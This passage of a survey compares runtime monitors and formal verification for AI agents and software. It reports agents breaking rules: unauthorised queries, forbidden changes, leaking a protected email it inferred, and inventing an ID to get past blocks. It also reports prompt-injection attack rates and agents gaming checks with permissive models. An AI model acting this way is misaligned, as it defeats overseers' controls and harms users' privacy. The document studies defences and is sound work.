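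The team tested an approval rule on a system in which several agents look for links between drugs and health problems. Before an agent can query the US drug-label database, it needs a supervisor's approval from the same session. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none in 15 runs with it. The final answers were correct in all 30 runs. FORGE blocked 40 calls, and the agents then registered for approval and tried again. The average run took 67 seconds with FORGE and 59 without it. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the shop's rule about large refunds, but the test was small, with three questions asked five times each.

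Rules against planted instructions cost much more. On AgentDojo, the team ran a GPT-4o agent through 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones, five times each. When the only defence was to keep repeating the user's request to the agent, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.7% of the ordinary tasks. The researchers then added three other defences, one at a time:

- **A strict data-flow policy** forbids consequential calls once the agent has read untrusted content. It cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks.
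- **A provenance policy** checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. The rates were 0.9% and 62.5%.
- **A list of permitted tools**, which a language model picks for each task, gave 3.1% and 73.4%.

Even the better FORGE policy prevented about a quarter of the ordinary work from getting done. An organization that would lose little from a successful attack might reasonably prefer the list of tools.

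### Did the proof make the difference?

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) added a formal proof to the check. A language model turns a plain-language request, such as "the agent may not email outsiders", into a Python function and a list of conditions that the function must meet. After automatic tests, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the language model gets the error and revises the function.

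While the agent works, another language-model step reads what it is about to do and fills in the function's inputs. As in ActGov, the proof takes these inputs as given. The researchers acknowledge that a person has to check the conditions.

The team tested four language models on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents in ten settings such as finance and commerce. Without a defence, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. None succeeded with VeriGuard, but none succeeded either when a language model read the same information and judged whether the action complied with the policy. Under attack, the agents completed 57% to 85% of their work with VeriGuard and 40% to 68% with the language model as judge.

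The proof probably doesn't explain that difference. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one by one, the attack rate had reached zero before they added formal verification, by their own account. They also compared several responses to a violation, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
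| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop the tool call and return nothing | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain it and also stop the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

With plain blocking, VeriGuard did about as well as the judge, whose agents completed 40.2% of tasks with this language model. Most of VeriGuard's advantage therefore seems to come from telling the agent what it did wrong. Blocking is still necessary, because explanations without blocking let some attacks through.

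The airline gates also give a reason whenever they block an action. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some of their gain may come from this message, and they haven't compared it with a refusal that gives no reason. A shop that installs a refund monitor should probably write the message "this refund needs a manager's approval" as carefully as it writes the rule.

VeriGuard sometimes blocks actions it should allow. On a test of rules about what particular users may do on websites, 8.7% of its refusals were wrong with GPT-4o and 5.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made no mistakes on a second test, about access to hospital databases.

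### Hiding data as well as blocking calls

If a customer's record contains an order number that an agent needs and a private note that it shouldn't read, blocking the request withholds both. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a boundary between agents and a company's systems that can change what passes through as well as block it. It can narrow a search, remove records or fields from the reply, or mask part of a text. Cedar rules determine what it does. The owner of the data sets the maximum access, and the researchers prove, under stated conditions, that rules for a particular agent can only reduce it.

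All four researchers work at Redpanda, which runs a version of this system in production. They tested a simplified version on 71 tasks in imitations of Jira (which tracks software problems) and ServiceNow (which handles support requests). The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. In the main comparison, every agent had six data-handling rules in its prompt, and the boundary was the only difference.

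A run failed if the agent received protected data, included an exact protected value in its answer, or made a forbidden change. The failure rate was 57.6% with the prompt alone and 0.2% with the boundary added. The researchers' preferred estimate, which weights each family of similar tasks equally, is a reduction of 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

With the prompt alone, the three kinds of failure occurred at very different rates. Protected data reached the agent in 52.1% of runs, and a prompt has little influence over what a tool puts in its reply. Forbidden changes, which are most like the shop's unapproved refunds, happened in 5.5% of runs and never with the boundary. Exact protected values appeared in 3.7% of answers, compared with 0.2% with the boundary. The prompt had already reduced these disclosures substantially, since agents without the six rules revealed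 such values in 27.5% of runs.

In a further test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, controls on calls and whole records prevented failure in 46.7% of runs. That share rose to 69.4% when the boundary also removed protected fields from replies, and to 100% when it also masked text in replies and restricted which fields the agent could write.

The boundary also stopped some of the requested work. A language model acting as judge found that agents fulfilled 79.1% of requests with the prompt alone and 60.9% with the boundary. Twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something the policy denied or held for approval, so no agent could complete them with the boundary in place. These tasks account for at most 17 of the 18 percentage points lost. But with the prompt alone, agents had often broken a rule while fulfilling a request, and the share of runs that were both useful and safe rose from 22.0% to 58.9% with the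 boundary.

### The figures together

In this table, OBPE (Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement) is Redpanda's boundary. Each arrow runs from the result without the system to the result with it.

| Test | Language model | Rule-breaking | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline gates, τ²-bench | GPT-4o mini | – | 29.6% → 42.0% |
| Airline gates, τ²-bench | GPT-5.2 | – | 61.2% → 71.6% |
| FORGE, τ²-bench airline | average of three | – | 74.7% → 81.5% |
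| FORGE, τ²-bench retail | average of three | – | 86.3% → 87.4% |
| FORGE, drug research | GPT-4.1 | 40 queries → 0 | 15 of 15 → 15 of 15 |
| FORGE (provenance), AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% of attacks | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| VeriGuard, Agent Security Bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% → 0% of attacks | 42.1% → 63.3% |
| VeriGuard, Agent Security Bench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% → 0% of attacks | 89.0% → 85.1% |
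| OBPE, imitation business systems | average of four | 57.6% → 0.2% of runs | 79.1% → 60.9% |

The systems can't be ranked by their rule-breaking figures, which count different things: unauthorised queries, successful attacks, and runs in which data reached an agent. A dash marks tests that measured success by the final state of the database.

The figures in the last column also weren't all measured the same way. VeriGuard's figures come from agents under attack, while FORGE's AgentDojo figures come from tasks without attacks. For OBPE, a language model judged whether the agent had fulfilled the request, even if the request was forbidden. Only the airline tests use the same tasks. Of these, the two with GPT-5.2 are the most comparable, although different language models played the customer.

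The figures support the claims that live agents break written rules and that checks outside the agents prevent most of the violations those checks cover. Whether agents then complete more or fewer tasks depends on the rules and on what happens after a check blocks an action.

### Following every rule and still failing

In task 39 of the airline test, the agent proposes a forbidden call and a gate blocks it. The agent then keeps proposing calls that the gate blocks, without finding a plan that the policy permits. Although the gate blocked every forbidden call, the agent failed all five attempts with GPT-4o mini and the customer got no help. The shop's agent could likewise keep proposing an 800-euro refund without ever asking a manager.

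An agent can also obey every restriction on its tools and still defeat their purpose. In four of 1,065 runs with Redpanda's full boundary, the agent's answer contained a protected email address it had never received. The agent had worked out the address from the person's name and the usual format of the company's addresses. In some of these runs, it gave the address while explaining why it wouldn't disclose it.

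*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, reports a much worse outcome than any of these experiments. It covers VeriGuard but not the other three systems. One of the studies used τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Its checks blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents often found another unsafe way to continue, such as making up a user's identification number.

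This conflicts with the idea that blocking bad calls generally helps agents complete the task, but not necessarily with the airline results. A success rate below 5% could still be an improvement if the agents would have done worse without checks. The airline's cancellation gate also had the advantage of looking up the facts in the database, so an agent couldn't get past it with an invented number.

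The review also includes a more encouraging result, from a system called Agent-C. It restricts the language model while the model is writing a call, so that only a permitted call can come out, rather than rejecting calls after they are finished. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

Dantas and colleagues caution that the discouraging result comes from a single study. They gave seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating, meaning further studies are likely to produce quite different numbers.

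### Who wrote the rules and the tests?

In all four projects, the team that built the system also wrote the rules or had its own language model write them. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same tasks they had used to choose the final set. They repeated the test with new random seeds but the same tasks. They note that a fairer test would choose the gates first and then try them on unfamiliar tasks. Four gates also cover few of the rules in a typical policy, since Hong and colleagues found 42 rules that code could enforce in one airline agent's policy.

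The choice of tasks can greatly change the result. The gates raised success by 30.0 percentage points on eight airline tasks picked for their many violations, compared with 12.4 points on all 50. FORGE leaves out the benchmark's telecom tasks because the best agents already pass more than 98% of them. That seems reasonable, but it removes tasks on which a monitor has more room to lower success than to raise it.

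Millstone and colleagues took the most care over procedure. They fixed the tasks, policies, prompts, scoring and rules for excluding runs before the main run. They also disclosed that 39 of the 3,621 runs didn't finish, nearly all because of one software fault. The estimated reduction in failures was 41.2 percentage points, but it would be 33.8 if every missing result had gone against the boundary. A separate fault in the imitation systems affected searches in 116 runs, and excluding those runs gives an estimate of 40.5 points.

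Fixing the tasks in advance stops a team from adjusting them to the results, but the team can still design them to suit its product. The policy was supposed to intervene in 66 of Redpanda's 71 tasks. In the other five, an agent asks for something harmless and should get it unchanged, but five tasks are too few to estimate how often the boundary would obstruct ordinary work. Language models also judged usefulness, with no human check. A second judge gave lower scores, but the pattern was the same.

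In the airline experiment, Reddy and colleagues also didn't test whether a simpler change, stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt, would have produced the same gain. Stronger wording wouldn't help when a customer lies about a booking, because the agent would be applying the rule to false information. They leave open whether it would prevent the other failures.

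## Why do systems with proofs still fail, and what ties a proof to the running system?

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three systems whose developers had published machine-checked proofs. A proof covers every run, while an experiment can only try some of the things an agent might do, so a system with a proof should have no bugs of the kind the proof rules out.

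### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

The three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, are research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several servers. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, and such protocols are hard to get right. During a search that took more than eight months, the researchers looked specifically for protocol mistakes and found none. They traced two of the 16 bugs to specifications, three to verification tools and eleven to the "shim layer", the code that connects the proved part of a system to the disk, the network and the users.

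One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. A client that gets no answer resends its request, so the server has to recognise duplicates and carry out each request only once. IronFleet's server did this, but its specification didn't require it. The researchers changed seven lines of code to switch the feature off, and the program still passed verification. A shop whose specification had the same gap could prove that every refund has an approval and still pay each one twice.

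IronFleet's developers didn't consider this a bug. They already knew about the gap and thought it was outside the property they had set out to prove. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear.

A bug in IronFleet's build program could make it accept any program, including one that asserted something false. The build program ran the verifier on each file and read the number of errors from its output. If the prover (the part that searches for proofs) crashed, the verifier reported zero errors in one message and the crash in the next, but the build program stopped reading after the first message. This could happen in practice because IronFleet's download package contained incompatible libraries that kept the prover from starting.

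Verdi's shim layer saved a snapshot of a server's data after every 1,000 events so that the server could recover from a crash. But the code erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between those two steps lost the data.

One of the eleven shim-layer bugs involved proved code. Verdi's tools translate the proved program into an ordinary programming language. If a server came back after missing more than 500,000 requests, a function in the translated program ran out of memory and crashed the leading server. The proof covered the function's output but not its memory use.

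Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems that do similar work. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in protocols, and each system had at least one of these. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, objected that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques at the same cost. The objection is reasonable, because the study is good evidence that proofs keep bugs out of the code they cover but doesn't show whether spending the same money elsewhere would have made a company's systems more reliable.

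### CompCert, a compiler with a proof

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs and found bugs in every compiler they tested.

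One of those compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translations preserve the meaning of the source code. Csmith led the team to a mistake in how CompCert translated this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1. Since −1 is smaller than either, the function should return 1, but CompCert's translation returned 0. This mistake and five others like it were in an unproved part of the front end, the stage that reads the source code. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end.

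Another fault was in the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which the proof relied on. The description didn't mention that a certain number in an instruction has to fit into 16 bits, so CompCert sometimes produced instructions with larger numbers. Its developers had counted on the assembler, the unproved program that runs next, to reject these instructions, and it did.

By early 2011, after about six years of computing time, Yang and colleagues could no longer find wrong translations by CompCert's development version. They found no bugs in its middle stage, which rewrites the program to make it faster, though they had found bugs in that stage of every other compiler they tested.

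### What seL4's proof assumes

seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating-system core that keeps programs separate from each other. Its developers proved that its C code does exactly what its specification describes. They also publish a list of what could still go wrong, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main items are:

- about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code (on ARM processors)
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel
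- hardware that works as described and that nobody has tampered with
- correct management of the processor's caches
- devices such as network cards, which can write to memory directly and could overwrite the kernel
- some conditions on how the kernel uses its own memory, which people worked out without a proof that the list is complete

A separate secrecy proof covers only the information leaks included in its formal model. It doesn't cover timing, so one program might still obtain information about another from how long an operation takes.

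For some processors, the project leaves the compiler off the list because a tool checks the compiled kernel against the C code. On those processors, this check would catch a bug like the one in CompCert's front end. The project lists the proof checker but considers the other items much more likely to cause problems.

Each item is specific enough for an engineer to act on. If the computer has a network card that writes directly to memory, for instance, someone has to verify the card's driver too. Monitors for agents rely on similar assumptions about the systems they run on. Tether's trusted base, for example, includes the operating system's kernel.

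### Four ways for a guarantee to fail

A proof about the shop's refund monitor would give the shop a guarantee of this form:

*if the assumptions about the environment are true, the proved code meets the specification.*

This can let the shop down in four ways:

1. **The specification is wrong.** The code does what the specification requires, but the shop needed something else, such as paying each refund only once.
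2. **An assumption is false.** Chapar's developers assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a method of sending messages that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite newer data. (CrowdStrike's engineers made the same kind of mistake about their sensor.)
3. **The tool is faulty.** It reports a proof that doesn't exist, as IronFleet's build program did.
4. **Other code does the damage.** Verdi's snapshots are an example.

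Proved code can break its specification only if the code contains a mistake and a second mistake, in the verification tool, hides it. Similarly, a faulty specification leads to a failure only if the code also misbehaves in a way the specification happens not to forbid. In unproved code, a single mistake is enough. Fonseca and colleagues think the need for a second mistake helps explain why they found no protocol bugs.

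One way to test a specification is to break the program on purpose. If the shop deletes the monitor's check on the running total and the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require the check. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that does this by disabling random pieces of code. On three IronFleet functions, it took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to disable the protection against duplicates and still pass verification.

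This method finds requirements that the code meets but the specification omits. It would have missed the split refund in the shop's first rule, because neither the monitor nor the specification addressed it.

Engineers can test verification tools the same way, by giving the verifier an obviously false statement and checking that it gets rejected. This test would have exposed the fault in IronFleet's build program immediately. But a verifier can reject one false statement and accept another, and faults in Lean's proof checker allowed this under certain conditions.

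Fonseca and colleagues' toolkit, which combines such tests with simulated network and disk errors, detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They built it after finding those bugs, so the figure is a poor guide to how many unknown bugs it would catch.

### Refinement: proving that the code follows the design

Many proofs are about a design, and the code can drift from it, as it did in Amazon's DNS automation. A refinement proof closes this gap by showing that every run of the code corresponds to a run that the design's formal model allows.

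In the shop's formal model, *u* is the total of unapproved refunds in euros, and the monitor allows another refund of *x* if *u + x* ≤ 500. Suppose the code counts in cents. It stores the total as *c* and allows a refund of *r* cents if

*c + r ≤ 50,000.*

An engineer first writes down how the two descriptions correspond, which here is *c* = 100*u*. She then has to prove that, at every step, the formal model allows any refund the code allows, and that *c* still equals 100*u* afterward.

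This may be false, even though it looks too obvious to need proving. Programs often store whole numbers in 32 bits, which can hold values up to 2,147,483,647. In a language such as Java, a sum above that limit wraps around and becomes negative. Suppose the agent has paid 400 euros, so *c* is 40,000, and now proposes a refund of 2,147,483,600 cents, or about 21 million euros. The code computes *c + r* as −2,147,443,696, which is less than 50,000, so it allows the refund.

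The formal model doesn't allow it, so the refinement proof fails at this step. The engineer can fix the code by rewriting the check as *r* ≤ 50,000 − *c*, which can't wrap around as long as *c* stays between 0 and 50,000. Once the refinement proof succeeds, the invariant the shop proved for its formal model also holds for the code.

The proof in *seL4* runs from an abstract specification down to the C code in this way. According to the seL4 project's website, this rules out whole classes of common programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, without a separate proof for each. A program with such an error could do things its specification doesn't allow, so it would not be a refinement.

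Every refinement proof stops at some level of the system, and everything below that level remains an assumption. A refinement proof also needs a team that can write it and keep it up to date, and Cedar's developers decided against one. *How We Built Cedar* explains that they could have written the whole product in Lean, but few programmers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and the resulting program would have been hard to debug. They could also have tried to prove their ordinary code correct, but the tools for that couldn't handle much of the standard library.

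### Differential testing: Cedar in two versions

Cedar's developers instead wrote its main components twice, once in Lean and once in Rust. The Lean version is the formal model they use for proofs, and it has about 1,700 lines because they wrote it to be easy to read. Customers run the Rust version, which has about 15,700 lines, including a component for reading policy files that has no Lean counterpart.

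Differential testing connects the two versions. Every day, a program generates millions of random policies, requests and stored records, gives them to both versions and compares the answers. If the answers differ, at least one version is wrong, and a person has to find out which.

The team also tests properties of the Rust code directly. For example, if a program prints a policy as text and reads the text back in, the result should be the policy it started with. By the time of the paper, the team had found these bugs:

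| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Proofs about the Lean version | 4 |
| Comparing the Rust version with the Lean version | 10 |
| Testing properties of the Rust version | 11 |

All four bugs found by proof were in Cedar's policy validator. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed it because such inputs almost never come up by chance. The developers found it when they tried to prove that the validator always finishes.

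The ten differences included mistakes on both sides. For instance, the Lean version wrongly rejected a valid internet address, and a package that the Rust version used to read addresses had a bug. In one case, neither version was clearly wrong. They measured the length of a text differently, since a letter such as "é" can count as one character or as two bytes. The developers removed the length feature because they concluded it would confuse users.

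The paper also lists nine bugs that the random tests missed, including the validator's endless loop. Another was in the Rust code for the operator "in", which Cedar policies use to check whether a user belongs to a group. A mistake there could give the wrong people access. Several others involved malformed policies, which the test program rarely produced because it generates well-formed ones.

A more basic limit is that both versions can contain the same misunderstanding. If the same people write the Lean and Rust code and misread a requirement, both will give the same wrong answer every time.

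The method would suit the shop. Someone could write a second refund monitor in a few dozen lines, ignoring speed, and run the same random calls through both. A test that included very large refunds would find the sum that wraps around.

### ModelPlex: checking the formal model against the physical world

When software controls a machine, the proof's assumptions concern things like friction, which testing the code cannot confirm. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems (2019)* points out that a safety proof applies to a real machine only to the extent that the formal model describes it adequately. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed ModelPlex, a method that turns the formal model into a check the machine can run while it operates.

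Suppose the shop has a robot cart in its warehouse. The formal model has one variable, the cart's speed *v* in metres per second, and one assumption, that braking lowers *v* by at least 2 m/s every second. At that minimum rate, a cart moving at 4 m/s takes 2 seconds to stop and averages 2 m/s, so it travels at most 4 metres. The shop can therefore prove that a cart moving at 4 m/s never hits a shelf if it starts braking at least 4 metres away.

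To check the assumption, a monitor reads the speed every tenth of a second. Call one reading *v* and the next one *v⁺*. If the brakes work as assumed, the speed has fallen by at least 0.2 m/s between the two readings, unless the cart has stopped:

*v⁺ ≤ max(0, v − 0.2).*

On a wet floor, the brakes slow the cart by only 1 m/s every second. The first two readings are 4.0 and 3.9 m/s. The second should have been 3.8 m/s or less, so the monitor detects the problem after a tenth of a second.

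By then the cart has rolled about 0.4 metres and has 3.6 metres left. With these brakes it would need another 7.6 metres to stop, so the monitor has to trigger a fallback, such as a separate emergency brake, that slows the cart by at least 2.1 m/s every second. If the cart has nothing that strong, it will hit a shelf even though the monitor correctly detected the danger.

ModelPlex monitors also check the controller's decisions before the machine carries them out. If the cart's controller tries to speed up when it should brake, the monitor can reject the decision and brake instead. As with the agent behind a refund monitor, nobody has to verify the controller itself.

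Most formal models of machines are harder to turn into a check than this one. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots (2016)* explains that they contain differential equations and leave some choices open, so a robot can't check its movements simply by running the model alongside them. ModelPlex derives the check through an automatic proof, so engineers don't have to rely on their own algebra.

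Sensor error can also make working brakes look faulty. If each speed reading can be off by 0.05 m/s, readings of 4.0 and 3.9 might come from true speeds of 4.05 and 3.85, and the brakes may be fine. The monitor must either brake hard before a fault is confirmed or wait for more readings while the cart keeps moving. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems (2018)* extends the method to uncertain measurements like these. It also makes clear that a monitor detects a physical deviation only by its effects, so the deviation has already begun when the fallback starts. The shop would be wise to make the cart brake earlier than the proof requires.

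### Comparing logs with the formal model

Logs can provide a similar check for software. According to the documentation for P, a language for writing formal models, teams that had checked their designs valued finding bugs this way, but kept asking how to connect the design to the code they shipped.

Trace validation is one way to tie a proof to the running system. An engineer records what the system did and has a program search for a run of the formal model that matches the record. If no such run exists, the code and the model are inconsistent.

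The search is harder when several things happen at once. Suppose the shop's log contains only start and end times:

| Call | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| approve(A17) | 10:00:00 | 10:00:04 |
| refund(A17, 800) | 10:00:03 | 10:00:06 |

The two calls overlap, so the approval may have taken effect before the refund. The log is therefore compatible with the refund rule. If the refund had ended before the request for approval started, no possible order would have satisfied the rule, and the check would have failed.

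*OmniLink* (Hackett, Wrench and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for a valid order in this way. The tool found a previously unknown bug in BAT, a data structure that several programs can change at the same time, and BAT's developers confirmed the bug. The tool doesn't assume that the system, its logging or the formal model is correct, so someone has to investigate each failure to find out which of the three is wrong.

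The check can also become part of everyday development. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform behind one of Microsoft's cloud services, where automated tests compare the code with a formal specification as developers change it. This helps keep the two consistent. The team found six subtle bugs in the design and the code before they could affect customers.

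Until recently, the main obstacle was the months experts needed to write a formal model of a large system. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) give this work to coding agents, which read the source code and write a formal model together with invariants. The agents then add logging to the real system, run it, and correct the model until it matches the logs.

An agent with this task can easily cheat by making the formal model so permissive that every log matches. Specula guards against this by also running a model checker, because a formal model that allows almost anything will reach states that break the invariants. Specula then tries to reproduce each violation in the real code, so a violation that exists only in a bad formal model doesn't count as a bug.

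In 48 open-source systems, Specula found 249 bugs and reproduced all of them. The team had reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. These results are strong evidence that the formal models are good enough for finding bugs. They are weaker evidence that a system has no bugs when Specula finds none, because agents also write the invariants, partly by inferring them from the code. If a mistake is consistent throughout the code, an agent may take it for the intended behaviour.

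Silaş and Crăciun (2026), in *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking*, apply the idea to a running system. Kubernetes runs programs for many teams on shared computers and keeps a log of requests. Their tool replays this log against a formal specification of which team may access what. If one team has gained access to another's area, the tool raises an alert and continues with the next entry. So far they have tried it only on a test cluster on their own machines.

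The formal model covers only one of the two kinds of role through which Kubernetes grants permissions. The alert for access between teams depends on finding a matching permission in the model, so it seems the alert would miss access granted through the other kind of role. The tool also assumes that the log lists events in the right order.

Silaş and Crăciun state that trace checking doesn't prove the system correct. A valid log is evidence about only one run. The check also comes too late to prevent anything, since the money has left the shop by the time the refund is in the log. But if the payment service keeps its own log, the check can reveal a payment that never went through the monitor, which a proof about the monitor can't do.

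### Why aviation still counts tests

Regulators sometimes decide how much testing is enough. *How We Built Cedar* mentions that the US aviation authority, the FAA, requires tests of critical flight software to meet a standard called modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

The shop's monitor denies a refund if the amount is above 500 euros and no approval is on record. Three tests satisfy the standard for this decision:

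| Test | Amount | Approved | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | no | deny |
| B | 6,000 | yes | allow |
| C | 300 | no | allow |

Tests A and B differ only in the approval, and tests A and C differ only in the amount. The verdict changes in both pairs, so each condition affects the verdict.

A monitor with 5000 typed in place of 500 passes all three tests, so they can't replace a solver. But they run the compiled program on a real computer, so they can expose a faulty compiler, a missing library or an approval field that never arrives. A proof about the policy assumes that none of these faults occur.

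## What happened where checked code controls money?

Smart contracts are programs stored on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. They can hold money, usually as tokens (units of a digital currency or other asset), and pay it out as their code directs, without an operator's approval.

This makes smart contracts an unusually hard test of invariants. Anyone can read the code of most large contracts, call their functions with any values, and keep whatever comes out. By March 2025, attacks on financial smart contracts had cost more than 11 billion dollars, according to Chen, Minwalla and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Control Flow Integrity on DeFi Smart Contracts*. (DeFi, short for "decentralised finance", means financial services built from smart contracts.)

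Unlike the shop's refund agent, a smart contract on Ethereum can also make a payment, check an invariant afterwards and cancel the whole transaction if the check fails. This is possible because Ethereum, a leading blockchain for smart contracts, makes each transaction take effect completely or not at all.

### A rounding error that repeats

A solvency invariant requires a contract to hold at least as much as it owes. Suppose the shop runs a loyalty scheme as a smart contract. Customers deposit coins and receive points, and they can always exchange 3 points for 2 coins. The contract holds 100 coins and has issued 150 points, so it owes exactly what it has. The invariant is

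*coins held ≥ ⅔ × points issued.*

A deposit of 1 coin should earn 1.5 points, but the contract handles only whole numbers. Suppose the programmer rounds up to 2:

| Step | Coins held | Points issued | Coins owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Deposit 1 coin, receive 2 points | 101 | 152 | 101⅓ |
| Deposit 1 coin, receive 2 points | 102 | 154 | 102⅔ |
| Deposit 1 coin, receive 2 points | 103 | 156 | 104 |
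| Return 6 points, receive 4 coins | 99 | 150 | 100 |

The customer has paid in 3 coins and taken out 4. A program can quickly repeat this 100 times, emptying the contract and leaving nothing for the holders of the original 150 points. If the contract rounds down to 1 point instead, each deposit adds 1 coin to the contract and only ⅔ of a coin to what it owes, so the invariant holds.

An inductive proof would catch the mistake at the first deposit, where the contract holds 101 coins and owes 101⅓. An obvious test, in which a customer makes one deposit and cashes in the points, would miss it. If the contract rounds payouts down, she never gets back more than she put in, whatever the amount. She profits only by combining several deposits.

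### Guards learned from past transactions

In *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether invariants could have stopped real attacks on 42 Ethereum contracts. The 27 attacks took place between 2020 and 2022 and caused losses of more than 2 billion dollars.

The researchers collected 23 templates for guards, which are invariants that a contract checks as it runs. One template is "at most __ tokens may leave in one call". Their tool, Trace2Inv, filled in the blanks for each contract using 70% of its transactions from before the attack. It generally set a limit at the highest value in those transactions. It adopted a yes-or-no rule, such as "only a user's own account may call this function, not another contract", only if none of those transactions had broken it. The researchers then tested the guards on the other 30% and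 on the attack.

They also worked out by hand whether an attacker who knew about a guard could adapt the attack and make a similar profit:

| Guard | Attacks blocked (of 27) | Of these, attacker could adapt | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the computing budget a caller supplies | 18 | 17 | 2.4% |
| Upper limits on values used to calculate payments | 18 | 6 | 1.6% |
| Users' own accounts only | 15 | 0 | 0.2% |
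| Best combination for blocking attacks | 23 | 3 | 3.99% |
| Best combination with under 1% false alarms | 20 | 2 | 0.28% |

The first guard ties for the most attacks blocked by a single guard, but it's nearly useless against anyone who has read the code, because the caller chooses the budget. The third may also stop working, because Chen and colleagues expected a planned change to Ethereum to let attackers bypass it completely.

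On the four contracts measured, running the combined guards added between 0% and 0.68% to the fees users pay for computation. The 0.68% figure depends on cheaper instructions that compilers didn't yet fully support, and without them the upper figure was 4.09%.

The results for the combinations probably overstate their performance somewhat, because the team tried many combinations and picked the best ones on the same 27 attacks. A false-alarm rate of 0.28% also means 280 legitimate transactions blocked in every 100,000. The researchers sampled ten of these false alarms and found no simple way for the user to get the transaction through. However, two transactions that first looked like false alarms were previously unreported attacks.

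Learned guards are based on what has happened so far, which isn't always what should happen. A guard that kept prices within their past range wrongly blocked 22.3% of transactions because prices had moved outside that range.

CrossGuard, a later tool from some of the same researchers, needs no history. It blocks unfamiliar combinations of function calls within one transaction, unless they fit a few patterns that the team considers harmless. Chen and colleagues report that it stopped 35 of 37 attacks, with a false alarm rate of 0.26%, and increased fees by an average of 3.53%. But they excluded attacks that need only one simple call, which CrossGuard can't detect, and attacks on bridges, the systems that move assets between blockchains.

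People can also write the guards themselves. Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, wrote an invariant for each of 28 attacked contracts, and all 28 attacks then failed. One added line prevents the most costly attack, which the team puts at about 900 million dollars. In that attack, the contract multiplied the number of recipients by the amount for each, and the product was so large that it wrapped around to zero, much as the shop's sum in cents became negative.

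The perfect score means less because the researchers knew each attack before they wrote the guard against it. They still failed to write guards for another 25 attacks within their limit of eight hours per case, which they partly attributed to their limited knowledge of the contracts. Three automatic tools together found only 2 of the 28 invariants.

The team replayed 108,637 earlier transactions to see how the guards would have affected honest users, and 98.3% came out unchanged. But two heavily used contracts account for 93% of those transactions, and only about 80% of the rest came out unchanged. Some of the changed transactions were attacks that the guards rightly stopped, but the team attributed 969 of the 1,526 changes to guards that were too strict. One guard, which let only the project's governors call a certain function, would have blocked 88 of the 93 earlier calls, all from a program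 that did routine maintenance.

### Code that cannot change, and changes that have to wait

Normally, nobody can change a smart contract's code once it is on the blockchain. This works like a permanent version lock, so any faults in the code stay too.

Many projects therefore make their contracts upgradable. Users send their calls to a small contract called a proxy, which forwards them to a second contract that contains the rules. To change the rules, the developers put a new contract on the blockchain and give the proxy its address. A proof about the old contract doesn't cover the new one, and whoever can change the address becomes part of the trusted base.

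A time lock limits that power by delaying each approved change for a fixed period, perhaps two days. During that time, users can inspect the new code and withdraw their money if they don't like the change.

### Compound: the repair had to wait too

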